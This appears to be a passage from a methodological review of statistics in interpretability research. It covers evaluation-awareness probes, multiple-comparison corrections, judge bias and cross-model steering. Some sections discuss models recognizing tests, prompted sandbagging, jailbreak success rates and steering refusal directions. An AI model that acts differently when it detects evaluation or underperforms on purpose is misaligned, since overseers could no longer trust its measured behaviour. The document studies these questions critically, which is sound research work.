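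Training on examples in which format no longer predicted the label reduced that error to 7.2%. This suggests a better signal is available, but the new probe may have learned some other difference between the datasets. Its conversational test prompts all came from one collection, and its benchmark-style user requests all came from one rewriting model. The experiment also used only one language model and a different training set from the 203 contrast items, so the 94.5% doesn't apply directly to the scaling studies.

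Carefully matched contrast items solve only part of this problem, because the prompts used to test the probe need the same matching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, length and style and differ in whether the wording indicates a test. But it evaluates the probe on sources that include real user chats and standard benchmarks, where format and vocabulary can again separate the classes.

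The probe's score is also a poor predictor of what a model does. Across Manek's 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy when asked directly is −0.09, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.54. Qwen 2.5-3B has the best AUROC in its family, but its accuracy on the direct question is slightly below chance. Nguyen and colleagues tried to use their probe directions to undo prompted sandbagging (deliberate underperformance that the prompt asks for). Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. Chaudhary and colleagues hope to forecast deceptive behaviour from the scaling law, but this requires a link between probe scores and behaviour that neither study found.

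### What remains of the law

Manek's results rule out a single smooth rise that holds in every family. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, differ in score by 0.098, and at about 30 billion parameters Qwen scores 0.144 higher than Gemma. These differences also contradict the claim that family has only a minor effect compared with model size.

Manek tested none of the ten models named in the original study, so it is still an open question whether scores rise with size in that study's four families. Manek's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models are different generations from the original Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1, and Manek's largest model has 32 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest in the original study. Manek also identifies the models only by family and size, while Chaudhary and colleagues used only instruction-tuned versions, so a difference in tuning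 could contribute to the disagreement.

Qwen is the only family that both studies tested, and their results for it largely match. Its scores do not rise steadily with size, and its 32B model peaks in the second layer. The studies differ on whether Qwen belongs among the models the law describes. Both sets of results are compatible with a weaker claim, that larger models score higher on average but with large exceptions. Testing the original law directly would require rerunning its ten models with the layer chosen on separate prompts, then checking whether a curve fitted to some of the models predicts the scores of the rest.

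## Thirty-seven models and 666 pairwise comparisons

Manek's 11 models form 55 pairs, few enough to examine the largest differences one at a time. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, which form 666 pairs. Even if all 37 were equally good at recognizing tests, about 33 pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 level by chance, so Nayan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Many researchers skip this correction or don't test for significance at all. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

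### Thirty-seven entries from four developers

Each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The AUROC in this test comes from the models' answers, so it measures what they can report. Nayan and colleagues also ran probes on the activations, using the SAD prompts from the scaling studies. Across models, the probe scores and the scores from the models' answers have a correlation of only −0.11.

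The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance at the 0.05 level. If none could do the task, about two would have passed by luck (37 × 0.05 = 1.85), so luck can't explain 24. The nine open models in the main results table, which score between 0.624 and 0.714, would also pass a stricter test. If half the transcripts are evaluations, a model needs an AUROC of about 0.55 to pass one test at the 0.05 level and about 0.58 to pass after a Bonferroni correction for 37 tests.

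However, a model can beat chance here by recognizing a prompt's format rather than recognizing that it is a test, and correcting for multiple testing can't reveal this. Gemma2-9B-Instruct had mostly been recognizing the format, and its score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose separately.

The sample also contains fewer than 37 independent models. The seven families come from four developers, because Llama 3.1 and 3.2 count as separate families, as do Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2 and Qwen3. Five Qwen3 networks appear twice, once with "thinking" mode on and once with it off, which leaves at most 32 distinct networks. Most of the others are base models and their tuned versions.

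The repeated networks have the same weights in both modes, so they show how much results can vary without a change of network. In the probe results, AUROC differed between modes by about 0.05 for two of the five networks, and the best layer in Qwen3-8B moved from 20 to 4. A gap of 0.05 between two entries in that table is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ.

### Five p-values and three answers

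With five tests, the Bonferroni correction counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/5, or 0.01. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, whichever effects are real, but it misses many real effects when there are many tests.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead. Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

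$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. The table applies both methods to five p-values, with $q$ = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
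| 3 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Significant results | | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The fourth p-value is slightly above its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. If the second had been 0.0205, it would have been above its threshold of 0.02 but still counted as significant, because the third is below its threshold and the procedure also counts every smaller p-value.

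Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. Three were significant under the Bonferroni correction, and four were significant under their new procedure, including the difference in deaths.

The choice between the two methods depends on how much harm a false positive would do. Someone choosing one probe to deploy as a safety monitor has good reason to use Bonferroni, since a single false positive could lead to the wrong choice. Someone screening hundreds of directions for follow-up experiments can tolerate a few false positives.

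With 666 comparisons, Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg set very different thresholds for significance. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.000075. Nayan and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg and found 381 significant differences, so the threshold for the largest significant p-value was 381/666 × 0.05, or 0.029. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes more lenient when many p-values are small. If its guarantee holds here, about 19 of the 381 differences (5%) could be false positives.

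But the 381 significant pairs are not separate findings, because a single split among the models could produce most of them. Suppose the models formed just two groups, 18 good detectors and 19 poor ones, with no differences inside either group. All 18 × 19 = 342 comparisons between the groups would be significant. The count therefore shows that the models differ, but it doesn't provide a detailed ranking. Nayan and colleagues make the same point about the top models, whose confidence intervals overlap.

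### Shared transcripts and shared ancestors

All 37 models were tested on the same 500 transcripts. If the sample contains many easy ones, most of the scores rise together. False positives therefore tend to occur together, although their expected number stays the same. Useless models would still produce about two on average, but perhaps none with most sets of transcripts and ten with an unlucky set.

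*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reanalyses a result from Mirzadeh and colleagues. They had reported that 21 of 25 language models did better on 100 original maths questions than on rewritten versions, using an informal criterion of one standard deviation, and suggested that the models had seen the originals during training. But the one published template used larger numbers than the original question, which makes arithmetic slips more likely. On that template, the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by about 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9. If other templates have the same flaw, this one property of the questions could explain much of the result in all 21 models.

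Bonferroni remains valid under any dependence, though Arawjo finds it too conservative when comparisons share test items. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that Benjamini–Hochberg still works under a form of positive dependence, which covers comparisons of many treatments with one control. Pairwise comparisons don't meet that condition because their errors can have opposite signs. If the transcripts happen to favour model B, then A − B comes out too low and B − C too high.

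Benjamini and Yekutieli left the pairwise case open. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, later proved that the procedure works when there are many groups and many observations, but their proof assumes a separate sample for each group. The 37 models share one sample, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Benjamini and Yekutieli's fallback, which is valid for any dependence between tests, divides $q$ by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$. This divisor is 2.28 for five tests and 7.08 for 666. In the example above, the fallback keeps only one result, the same as Bonferroni. Reporting how many of the 381 pairs remain significant under this version would remove the doubt.

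Liu and colleagues also consider errors of direction, that is, declaring the worse of two networks better. This is the practical danger, because two separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same true AUROC. In the limiting case where no two are equal, their result bounds the share of such errors at 2.5% instead of 5%.

A test of whether two particular networks differ is still valid if they share ancestry, but related models provide less evidence about untested models than unrelated ones would. No correction to the p-values solves this, because the corrections treat the models as fixed.

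### Tuning, size and fifteen correlations

Nayan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than model size. Tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07.

The first comparison is more reliable because a base model and its tuned version share their size and pretraining. The study includes at least 11 such pairs. If AUROC rose in all of them, a sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, would give a p-value of 0.001. Treating the five model families as the observations, instead of the pairs, raises it to 0.06. The evidence is reasonably good, but it rests on these few pairs, and the several hundred other comparisons add nothing to it.

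The ranking of tuning above size is less secure because it depends on the unit chosen for size. The models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a factor of 64. At 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, going from the smallest to the largest adds about 0.13, which is well inside the range for tuning. It is fairer to conclude that tuning a model has about the same effect as making it 5 to 270 times larger, if the size trend is real and has the same slope everywhere.

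Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness, including the transcript test, the probe score and how much a model's behaviour changes when a harmful request is presented as hypothetical or real. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognizing evaluations were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The p-value was below 0.001, under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, and controlling for model size barely changed the correlation.

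The other 14 are much weaker evidence that the measures are unrelated. With 32 models, a correlation of −0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.18, even if the models are treated as independent. Multiple-testing corrections reduce the risk of false positives, but they don't make a non-significant result proof of no relationship.

### A different judge

The framing experiment gave 35 models harmful requests in an original form and four reworded forms, for 140 tests of whether the framing changed how often a model complied. Only one of the 140 effects was significant when a keyword rule decided which responses counted as compliance, compared with 21 when Nayan and colleagues had a language model judge the responses.

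| Framing | Mean compliance, language-model judge | Mean compliance, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Presented as a real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Says a grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 18.1% |

The judges' average labels for the original prompts are almost identical, so comparing those averages would have revealed no problem, but the judges disagree about the effect of framing. Correcting for multiple testing would not reveal this disagreement, because the p-values being corrected were calculated by assuming that the judge's labels are correct.

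Finding 21 effects instead of one doesn't show that the language-model judge is right. It may detect refusals that the keyword rule misses, or it may grade responses more strictly when they reflect a serious framing. In a control that Nayan and colleagues ran with harmless, identical prompts, compliance differed by at most 0.8 points. This suggests that the pipeline adds little random noise, but it doesn't test whether framing affects the judge's grades, because the identical prompts had no framing.

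The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a test of one jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training. The jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. The rates were 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

A researcher who tries several judges and reports only the most interesting one has still run several analyses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They relabelled data from 37 social-science annotation tasks with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant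 effect. Honest researchers are also at risk, because even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by producing a false one. Baumann and colleagues advise registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

Human labels can correct a biased judge. In prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo recommends, people label a random sample of responses, and the researcher uses these labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. Suppose that, by the judge's labels, compliance falls by 5.8 points when a request is presented as real. If comparison with the human labels shows that the judge undercounts compliance by 4 points more under that framing than under the original, the corrected fall is 1.8 points. The confidence interval must also account for the uncertainty in the 4-point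 estimate. This correction is still needed when the judge closely agrees with people. For many numeric agreement measures, Arawjo found that the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". However, Baumann and colleagues found that related correction methods could increase the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The judge also matters for the −0.79 correlation, since one of the two measures being correlated is the framing effect. Nayan and colleagues say that their behavioural effect sizes rely mainly on the keyword rule. Recomputing the correlation with each judge's labels would show whether it depends on the choice of judge.

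### Twelve releases and 240 tests

Tests can also accumulate over time, because developers update their models and a researcher may rerun a published probe on every new version. If the probe is useless, 12 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. Testing four useless probes on 12 versions with five datasets makes 240 tests and about 12 expected false positives. A paper that describes only the version and dataset where a probe worked would omit the other 239 tests.

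Related versions make this worse. If a useless probe scores well by chance on one version, and the next version has similar activations, the probe will probably score well again on the same prompts. The second result looks like a replication but mostly repeats the first accident, which testing on new prompts would reveal.

Reusing one test set to pick the best of many probe variants inflates the score, just as picking the best layer does, even when the model never changes. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, points to work with Eric Loken on the "garden of forking paths", where multiple comparisons mislead without any deliberate search. The same problem affects a researcher who runs a single analysis but would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. Keeping a final test set that nobody uses during development prevents this problem.

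Fixing one primary comparison in advance takes little effort and adds a lot of statistical power. For example, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60, tested on 200 positives and 200 negatives, has about a 94% chance of being significant in a single planned test, but only about a 40% chance as one of 240 tests under Bonferroni. The researcher can still run the other 239 tests and report them as secondary, with their own correction. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that clinical trials do this too, but that the advertised benefits of a treatment often come from the secondary outcomes. The plan helps only if the paper bases its main claim on the primary comparison.

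With successive releases, nobody knows how many tests there will be, so neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini–Hochberg works in its usual form. One solution is to divide the 5% allowance over an endless series. The first release might get a threshold of 0.025, the second 0.0125, halving each time. The total never exceeds 0.05, but by the twelfth release the threshold is 0.000012. If the threshold instead shrinks with the square of the release number, it falls more slowly, from 0.030 at the first release to 0.0002 at the twelfth. Online versions of false discovery control add to the allowance after each significant result, so a probe that keeps working doesn't use it up. All these methods require the researcher to set each threshold before seeing the new result, and they can't correct p-values from an overused test set.

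### Pooling instead of correcting

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, reject the usual approach. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, so it makes little sense to build an analysis around that possibility. The errors that matter are getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. Corrections require stronger evidence without changing the estimate, so the results that pass are still likely to be exaggerated.

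Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together, along with how much they truly vary. It then moves each estimate towards the others, with noisy estimates moving furthest. Suppose a probe scores between 0.46 and 0.56 on 12 versions, each with a standard error of 0.029. Even if all 12 had the same true score, their measured scores would typically span about 0.09, so this range is little evidence that the versions differ. A hierarchical model would pull the 0.56 most of the way back to the average. If the scores had ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, it would have barely changed them.

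This suits studies like Nayan and colleagues' because the statistical model can include structure that multiple-comparison corrections ignore. It can group versions by base model, base models by family and families by developer, and account for the transcripts they all share. The analysis would then estimate the average effect of tuning and how much that effect varies, instead of counting significant pairs.

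A hierarchical analysis also requires more assumptions. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) explains that such an analysis will almost never make confident claims when true variation is small compared with the noise, but only if its prior and its model of the data are correct. With four developers, the data provide little information about how much developers differ, so the estimate will depend largely on the prior. A hierarchical model also can't replace missing comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits one hierarchical model to nine benchmarks, warns that priors can produce estimates for weakly supported contrasts even when no data connect the two sides. Nayan and colleagues tested no base version of Qwen3, so any estimate of how tuning changed Qwen3 would come from the other families.

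Gelman's second thoughts are about choices made outside the model. For example, a hierarchical analysis of all 140 framing effects would shrink the unreliable estimates, but the estimates it started from would depend on which judge had labelled the responses.

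## Steering methods rebuilt in thirty-six models

Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results from a few models, and readers assume it will work in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for three well-known methods in up to 36 models, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The team rebuilt each method from scratch in every model, so the results are about whether the procedure works across models, not whether a vector from one model works in another. The paper counts 14 model families, treating generations such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as separate. The models come from eight developers, and 20 of the 36 are Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models.

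### How the three methods work

Two of the methods build on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model will usually answer "late". Both methods try to store the task in one vector, so the model can perform it without examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They kept the heads whose averages most raised the probability of the right answer, ten of 448 in GPT-J. The sum of those heads' averages is the function vector. When they added it about a third of the way through GPT-J, on prompts without examples,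 accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2-70B it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These accuracies cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used an entire activation vector instead of searching for heads. They gave the model some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and saved one layer's activation vector at the final arrow. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activations at that layer with the saved vector. The model kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples.

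*DoLa* (2023) uses no vector and aims to make answers more factual. It turns an earlier layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and scores each plausible token by

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{early}}}$$

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 1.10, while one whose probability rises from 0.35 to 0.40 scores only 0.13, so DoLa picks the first even though the final layer gives the second a higher probability.

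| Method | Models in the original work | Models in Da Silva and colleagues | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Llama 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Function vectors | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, three sizes of Llama 2 | 36 | 32 |
| Task vectors | GPT-J, three sizes each of Llama 1 and Pythia | 29 | 26 |

### DoLa in ten models

The next table gives percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the model must choose the one true answer, and on the news part of FACTOR, where it must choose the correct continuation of a text.

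| Model | TruthfulQA | With DoLa | FACTOR | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

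On TruthfulQA, two models improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. The changes ranged from +6 to −5 points and averaged −0.1. Only Llama 1, from the model family on which DoLa was introduced, improved on both tests. The smaller changes are uncertain because an appendix gives somewhat different TruthfulQA figures for several models, including a 2-point gain for Qwen 2 7B instead of a 2-point loss.

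Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring, which added up the log ratios over an answer's tokens without first converting them to probabilities. The ratios were positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is sometimes the true one. With this scoring, DoLa seemed to raise the weight on true answers in eight of the ten models. But adding a positive constant to every token's ordinary score, without comparing layers, raised it in all ten. Like the sentiment probes that succeed on untrained networks, this length bias would have replicated in most models.

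### The best of two thousand settings

For function and task vectors, Da Silva and colleagues divide the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. They search over settings and report the peak:

$$\text{peak recovery}=\max_{n,\lambda,\ell}\ \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector}}{\text{accuracy with five examples}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of heads in the function vector, $\lambda$ multiplies its strength, and $\ell$ is the layer that receives it. With eight values each for $n$ and $\lambda$, a model with 32 layers has 2,048 possible settings. Task vectors require choosing only the layer. Each method was tested on nine tasks involving words, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating.

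The paper shows each model's scores as colours in a heatmap, and its numerical summary gives the share of model–task pairs that reached a given peak recovery.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

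Even the default row favors the method, because it uses the best layer and the better of two head counts. Todd and colleagues fixed the layer in advance for their main results.

Reporting only the best setting's accuracy favours the method, just as picking the best seed or layer favours a probe. Suppose a model gets 80% with five examples, and twenty settings of the vector each have a true accuracy of 40%, so the true recovery is 50%. The function-vector tests used 50 word pairs, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twenty would average 53%, an apparent recovery of 66%. The real inflation is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same word pairs.

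The failures are therefore strong evidence. In 24% of pairs, no function-vector setting reached half of the five-example accuracy, and someone who had to choose a setting before seeing the test results would do worse on average. The successes are less certain. The search raised the share of pairs above 90% recovery from 20% to 52%, partly through useful tuning and partly through luck. Da Silva and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing settings, whereas Hendel and colleagues picked their layer on a development set. Scoring the chosen setting on new word pairs would separate the effect of tuning from luck.

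The ratio is also generous because it doesn't subtract what the model can do without help. If a model gets 30% with no examples and 50% with five, a vector that does nothing has a recovery of 60%.

A failure could still come from a bug or from a search that missed the right setting. Software changes forced Da Silva and colleagues to leave Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector tests. But their code did reproduce decent task-vector results on every task in GPT-J, one of the original models, and then failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Function vectors did especially badly in Gemma 2-27B, and *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports no success in using them without examples in Gemma 3.

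The search also showed that the best settings vary a lot between models. For naming capitals, GPT-J got nearly its best result with two heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 showed no effect until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and its results kept improving up to 512. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind function vectors that a small set of heads carries the representation of a task. A researcher who had copied the original setting of ten heads would have concluded that Mistral has no function vector for capitals.

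### What an average can hide

The 52% of model–task pairs above 90% recovery could mean that about half the models pass that threshold on every task, or that every model passes it on about half the tasks. The difference matters a lot to someone using one particular model. The heatmap suggests a mixture, with translation out of English failing in many models and little other pattern.

The same problem arises with a mean gain over models. Here are two invented methods tested in eight models, with gains in percentage points.

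| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Method B | 20 | 0 | 21 | −1 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Both methods gain 10 points on average, and both averages are significantly above zero (for B, $p$ is about 0.03). A ninth model would probably gain about 10 points from A, but either 20 or nothing from B, because no model's gain from B is close to the average.

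The standard deviation distinguishes A from B, at 0.8 for A and 10.7 for B. The share of models that improve also distinguishes them, provided the author decides beforehand how large a gain counts as improvement. With a minimum of 5 points, eight of eight models improve under A and four of eight under B. If any gain counts, model 6 also improves under B, by a single point. Readers can't tell from either statistic that B's results form two clusters. To see that, they need every model's result, which takes one line per model in a table. They can also use those results to calculate a prediction interval for a new model, although the usual formula fits two clusters poorly.

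Da Silva and colleagues' second score, average recovery, takes the mean over all layers before choosing the best head count and strength. Alone, a value of 25% could mean a weak effect in every layer or full recovery in a quarter of them, but reporting the peak beside it distinguishes the two. Task vectors had high peaks and low averages, so they work in a narrow range of layers, and choosing the wrong layer can make the method look useless.

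### Datasets that resist steering

Da Silva and colleagues compared numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, attention types, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern that distinguished the models where steering fails. Task vectors worked better in larger models, and reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

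In an earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI risk. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from the activations for the two answers, then measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with the vector's strength. On several datasets, steering lowered that preference for almost half of the questions. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models they tested, so they concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

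With 40 datasets but only two models, the study could detect differences between datasets much better than differences between models. A standard deviation estimated from two models is nearly useless because the true value could plausibly be 30 times as large. The order of datasets from easiest to hardest to steer can also be similar in two models even if one responds far less to steering on all of them. The later results from 36 models show that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but they don't refute the 2024 finding because they concern other methods and tasks.

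In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a dataset hard to steer, using 36 datasets and one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two measurements of the activations predicted on which datasets steering would work badly.

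One measure is directional agreement. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the similarities are low, the vector averages directions that have little in common, and adding it to the activations for a new prompt may have unpredictable effects.

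The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. After projecting the activations onto it, Braun and colleagues compared the gap between the two groups' means with their spread, using the discriminability index:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 for normally distributed groups. Datasets with a high $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

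*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in 2026, develops the explanation further, arguing that steering is unreliable when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The thesis uses the same model and the same 36 datasets, so it adds detail to the existing evidence without extending it to other models or datasets.

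### A predictor or more models

Suppose a method works in 18 of 36 models. The 95% interval for its success rate, treating the models as independent, is 34% to 66%. Testing 100 models and finding 50 successes would narrow this to 40% to 60%, but someone with a new model would still have about a 50% chance of success. Now suppose a measurement on the activations splits the original 36 into two groups of 18, and the method works in 16 of one group and two of the other. A user whose model falls in the first group has about an 89% chance of success, and one whose model falls in the second can skip the method. The measurement is therefore far more useful for deciding whether to try the method than results from 64 extra models would be.

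It doesn't remove the need for a sample, though. The interval around 16 out of 18 is still 67% to 97%, and researchers can't find a predictor of failure in three models that all succeed. They also have to test any predictor on models that weren't used to find it, because one of the architectural features Da Silva and colleagues compared could easily have matched by chance.

A predictor is also worth using only if it has an advantage over simply trying the method. In one of the smaller models, building a function vector took 40 minutes and the full search took another 90, which is short enough to be practical. Directional agreement is more useful when success is hard to score, as with open-ended answers that need a judge, because it requires only the training examples.

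Braun and colleagues' predictors are promising, but they explain differences between datasets within one model. The researchers expect their results to extend to function vectors, but they did not test whether the predictors also explain why a method works in GPT-J and fails in Qwen 2 7B. Steering results already vary widely across 36 models, so testing this seems a better use of compute than adding another 36. Researchers could measure directional agreement for each existing model–task pair, set a cutoff using models from half of the developers, and check whether it also identifies the failures in models from the other half.

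## Carrying a direction from one model to another

Da Silva and colleagues rebuilt a steering method in every model, which requires new labelled examples for each one. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by carrying a tool from one model (the source) into another (the target). They tried this on all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 models with three tools: the refusal direction, the correctness direction and a probe that separates positive from negative reviews.

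### Fitting the map

Each unlabelled prompt gives a pair of last-token activation vectors, $x$ from the source and $y$ from the target. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts one from the other:

$$\hat{y}=\mu_y+(x-\mu_x)W$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average activations. The best map minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in $W$, which keeps the map from fitting noise. A direction is a difference between two averages, so the constants cancel, and we carry it to the other model by multiplying it by $W$ and rescaling the result.

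The general map uses 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another version adds prompts of the kind the tool works on. For refusal, these are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. The map never uses the labels of these prompts.

### The recovery ratio

Armstrong and colleagues compare the carried tool with the one built in the target itself, which they call native:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

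For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses, and $E_0$ is that share without steering. At one steering strength, the targets refused 2% of harmless prompts unsteered, 66% with their own directions and 45% with directions carried through the general map. Recovery with the general map was therefore (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67%. With task prompts in the map, the targets refused 67% of harmless prompts, a recovery of 102%.

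For the main results, the researchers steer each target at the lowest tested strength where its own direction makes it refuse half of the harmless prompts. They then average the ratios, and the table gives these averages with two kinds of 95% interval.

| Tool | Map | Recovery | Interval, resampling models | Interval, resampling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | General | 54% | 37 to 70 | 47 to 59 |
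| Refusal | With task prompts | 102% | 99 to 106 | 101 to 103 |
| Correctness, ARC | General | 16% | −23 to 46 | 2 to 30 |
| Correctness, ARC | With task prompts | 88% | 66 to 101 | 81 to 93 |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | General | 77% | 69 to 85 | 73 to 80 |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | With task prompts | 98% | 97 to 100 | 98 to 99 |
| Random direction, scored on refusal | General | 0% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

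The gap between the maps depends somewhat on the choice of strength. Over the whole range, refusal recovery is 67% with the general map and 95% with task prompts, which is a smaller gap than in the table but still a large one.

The last row gives the result for a random direction from the source model, carried through the same map. This control rules out the possibility that the map turns any vector into one that causes refusal. A random direction drawn in the target model recovered 1%. Untrained networks, the control used for probes, would not work here because they have no refusals to steer.

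For the sentiment probe, Armstrong and colleagues report accuracy instead of recovery. The carried probe was 7.8 points less accurate than the target model's own probe with the general map, and 0.2 points more accurate with task prompts. Carrying a probe can also reduce the need for labels. A probe carried using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews.

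### 110 pairs from 11 models

Each model appears in 20 of the 110 pairs, ten times as source and ten as target. Each pair shares a model with 37 of the other 109. If a model is unusual, all 20 of its pairs may be unusual.

This matters because recovery with the general map depends heavily on the target. Averaged over sources, refusal recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. Leaving out Qwen2.5-7B as a target would raise the overall average from 54% to about 59%. If recovery depended only on the target, the ten pairs that share a target would be ten copies of one number. The five seeds don't add evidence about other networks, because they all use the same ones. The average for each seed was between 53% and 55%.

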